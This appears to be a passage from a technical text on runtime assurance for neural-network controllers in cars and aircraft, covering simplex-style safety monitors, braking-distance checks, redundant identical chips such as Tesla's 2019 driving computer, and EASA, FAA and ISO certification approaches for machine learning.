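In a replicated system, only the monitor, the switch and the backup have to be deterministic. The replicas agree on one proposal from the model and on one set of sensor readings. Each replica then decides separately whether to accept the proposal, and the voter compares the replicas' commands.

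Take a car travelling at *v* metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. In each cycle of *T* seconds, the model proposes an acceleration *a*. The backup brakes at *b* metres per second squared until the car stops. If the replicas accept the proposal for one cycle and then have to brake, the car will need

*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / (2*b*)

metres. The first two terms are the distance it covers during the cycle, and the last is its stopping distance afterwards. The monitor accepts the proposal only if the obstacle is at least that far away.

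A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed for one 0.1-second cycle before braking, it needs 42 metres. If it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during that cycle, it needs 43.2 metres. When an obstacle is 43 metres away, the monitor therefore lets the car keep its speed but rejects the acceleration. After one cycle at constant speed the gap is 41 metres, so the monitor rejects constant speed too, and the car brakes and stops one metre from the obstacle.

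The guarantee comes from checking the backup before it is needed. If the car can stop safely now, and the monitor accepts only commands after which it can still stop safely, then braking will always be an option. This doesn't depend on how the model works or how often it is wrong.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to backups that engineers can't verify in advance, such as another neural network. The paper proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification. For example, the vehicle can store the last complete escape plan that passed the check and follow it if the next plan fails.

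In one of the two case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, yet the architecture provably prevented collisions. In the other, several robots coordinated their movements under a conventional optimising controller. The proof is strong evidence that the logic is right, but it applies to a real aircraft only to the extent that the mathematical model predicts how that aircraft moves.

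### How a checked proposal can still fail

The braking rule fails if its assumptions are wrong. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 66.7 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. With 41 metres available, it hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. All the replicas will make this error, because they assume the same value of *b*. An engineer can choose *b* for the worst road instead, but the monitor will then reject many commands that would have been safe on a dry road.

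The backup may be dangerous. Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. Designers need a backup that is safe to start from every state in which the monitor may trigger it, which is difficult in dense traffic.

A bad model also makes the system less useful, even if it never causes an accident, because the monitor interrupts normal operation each time it catches an unsafe output. At ten decisions a second, a model that makes one unsafe proposal in 10,000 will trigger the backup 3.6 times an hour. In a car, that means braking hard about every 17 minutes, which passengers won't accept.

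The monitor is a threshold test, so it is also subject to the consistent comparison problem, and the replicas must therefore agree on the measurement as well as the proposal. They must also all handle a missing proposal the same way. If every replica counts a proposal as rejected when it has not arrived by a fixed deadline, a slow model can run alongside a fast control loop without delaying it.

The designer must also decide when the model gets control back. In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) allows the system to return control to a neural network, and retrains the network during operation so that it makes fewer unsafe proposals. The paper tests this on a ground rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas controller. In a replicated system, whether the backup is in control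 is part of the state, so every replica has to switch back in the same cycle. If several replicas run the network, they also have to start using the new weights in the same cycle.

### The same eyes

One serious objection is that the monitor may need the same perception as the model. The braking rule is simple only because it takes the distance to the obstacle as given. If a neural network calculates that distance from the camera image and misses a person, the monitor will approve driving into that person.

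Independence matters here as it does in a vote. Suppose the model proposes driving on towards an unseen person in one decision out of 10,000, and the monitor uses a radar that misses one person in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the person in one decision out of ten million. Suppose instead that the monitor shares the model's camera, and that half of the model's errors have a cause, such as sun shining into the camera, that also makes the monitor miss the person. Both then miss the person in about one decision out of 20,000, so the monitor prevents only about half of the model's errors.

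How strong the objection is depends on what the monitor has to guarantee. Some guarantees don't require a neural network to interpret images. A monitor can keep an aircraft within its speed and attitude limits using only conventional sensors, and it can keep it from flying into the ground by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map.

A road vehicle is harder to protect, but its monitor can have a simpler task than the model. The model has to recognise what is on the road and predict what it will do, while the monitor may only need to check whether radar or laser measurements show anything solid within the stopping distance. The monitor will sometimes brake for a harmless object, and it may miss an object that reflects poorly. Reducing the speed makes the check easier because it shortens the distance over which the sensors have to be reliable. At 5 metres per second, the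 car can continue for one cycle and then stop within 3 metres instead of 42.

Simple measurements aren't enough to enforce some rules, such as stopping at a red light or obeying a police officer's hand signal, because the monitor has to recognise the light or the signal. The objection holds for these rules, and the designer has to show how often the model and the monitor's own recognition fail together. Runtime assurance therefore protects best against physical dangers that a monitor can detect with simple measurements.

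### Identical networks on two chips

The recorded output and the monitor both work with a single copy of the model. A designer may still want several copies, because with only one, a broken chip would stop the model or corrupt its output. If the copies have frozen weights and reproducible arithmetic, the designer can run them in lock-step and compare their results exactly.

Tesla's 2019 driving computer was an early design that put redundant neural-network chips in mass-produced cars. According to WikiChip, volume deliveries in the Model S and Model X began that March. According to Wccftech's *Tesla’s In-House SoC Is Built On 14nm, Has A 260mm² Area*, the two chips processed the sensor data separately and simultaneously. Each had its own memory and storage and started its own operating system. Tesla said the car could continue driving if either chip failed.

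*Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC*, a blog post based on Tesla's presentation, reports that the computer's redundant chips exchanged results in every iteration to detect errors. The computer then passed the final plan to a safety system, which validated it before any command went to the actuators.

The engineers designed the chip to work efficiently on one input at a time. WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla’s Neural Processor In The FSD Chip* gives safety as the reason. This choice also avoids the variation that batching causes in servers. Two chips of the same type that run the same compiled program on the same image can then perform every operation in the same order. A comparison between them can detect some faults and not others:

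| Fault | Does the comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A disturbance flips a bit and changes one chip's result | Yes |
| One chip stops working | Yes, because its result is missing |
| One chip's memory holds a damaged weight | Only once the weight changes a result |
| A dirty lens spoils the image that both chips receive | No |
| Both networks learned the same mistake | No |
| Both chips run software with the same bug | No |

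A damaged weight can go undetected for a long time. If it affects only the recognition of cyclists at night, the chips' outputs will match until the car encounters one. Because the weights are frozen, each chip can regularly compare a checksum of its weights with the correct value. It can also process a stored test image and check that the output exactly matches the known result. Neither test works if the network keeps learning.

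These tests also help after a disagreement, since two results alone don't show which chip is wrong. If a disturbance caused the error, running the same image again will usually make the results match, provided there is time before the decision point. If one chip fails its tests, the other can continue alone, but nothing then checks its results. A car that must keep comparing results exactly after one chip fails needs a third chip. A majority vote then identifies the faulty one, and the other two can still check each other.

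Redundancy limits the network's size because two chips that do the same work can't run a larger network than one. The chips must also share the car's limited power, and *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* (Cutress, 2019) reports that Tesla's engineers worked within a limit of 100 watts for the whole computer. A company that needs more computing power can give the second chip different work, which ends the exact comparison between the chips without visibly changing the hardware. The accounts from 2019 therefore can't establish how a car on the road today uses its two chips. A buyer or regulator would have to find out whether the current software still runs both copies, which results it compares, and whether they must match exactly.

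### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities currently limit learned components much more strictly than these designs suggest. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the approaches of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Both agencies begin with frozen models. EASA initially accepts only models trained before deployment by supervised learning, that is, from labelled examples. The FAA's first approvals will cover only what it calls "learned" systems, not "learning" ones. Neither approach covers models retrained in service, such as those in the Neural Simplex Architecture.

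The strictest limit on a learned component depends on how much harm its failure could cause. Aviation engineers assign components to development assurance levels, from A for those whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would not affect safety. EASA will not initially accept learned components at level A or B. A neural network that directly replaced the program in a fighter's or airliner's primary flight control computers would normally be at level A.

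EASA does not allow a model a lower assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. A designer who wants to assign level A to a monitor and a lower level to the model it supervises would have to justify the model's level by showing what happens when the model fails and the monitor has to respond. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors among the methods that EASA is still exploring for meeting its requirements.

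In the FAA's first example, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at level D, much less critical than a flight control computer. Collins and the FAA agreed on the evidence that would show compliance, including the network's intended operating conditions, its training data and its test results.

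Neither authority treats reproducible outputs as sufficient, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe no requirement that two copies match bit for bit. EASA instead asks developers to show that a trained model's behaviour doesn't degrade when it is converted for the aircraft's computer. The hardware and software must stay consistent with those the developers validated, and any change requires an analysis of which evidence is still valid. That rule would cover replacing one type of chip with another, which changed many outputs in the measurements described earlier.

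Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a model responds consistently to similar inputs, which is usually true, but near a decision boundary a small change in the input can turn "brake" into "continue". The FAA wants evidence on this point and lists sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly) among the characteristics for which developers must set requirements.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing an international standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It adds a development process for the learned model but leaves the existing software standard, DO-178C, in force for the code that runs the model. Engineers therefore still handle timing largely through conventional software engineering, including worst-case execution time analysis. The new standard also requires engineers to check, after integration, that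 the implemented model still performs like the trained one.

The first edition of the standard will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but in October 2026 EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The page describes AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic", although a frozen network on fixed hardware can repeat its results exactly.

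EASA's own texts are also at different stages. EASA (2026) lists Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, as guidance for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A proposed Issue 3, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

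### The road vehicle specification

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in the safety-related electronics of mass-produced road vehicles. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that a system is acceptably safe. It concentrates on machine learning in general and doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full international standard.

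The specification remains in force, but ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. By May, its catalogue entry listed two abandoned preliminary projects for a successor. The specification covers three sources of danger in an AI component: outputs that are not good enough, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Comparing the outputs of two identical chips addresses only random hardware errors. For the other two, a manufacturer needs evidence about the model itself, or a monitor that can detect an unsafe command without relying on the model.
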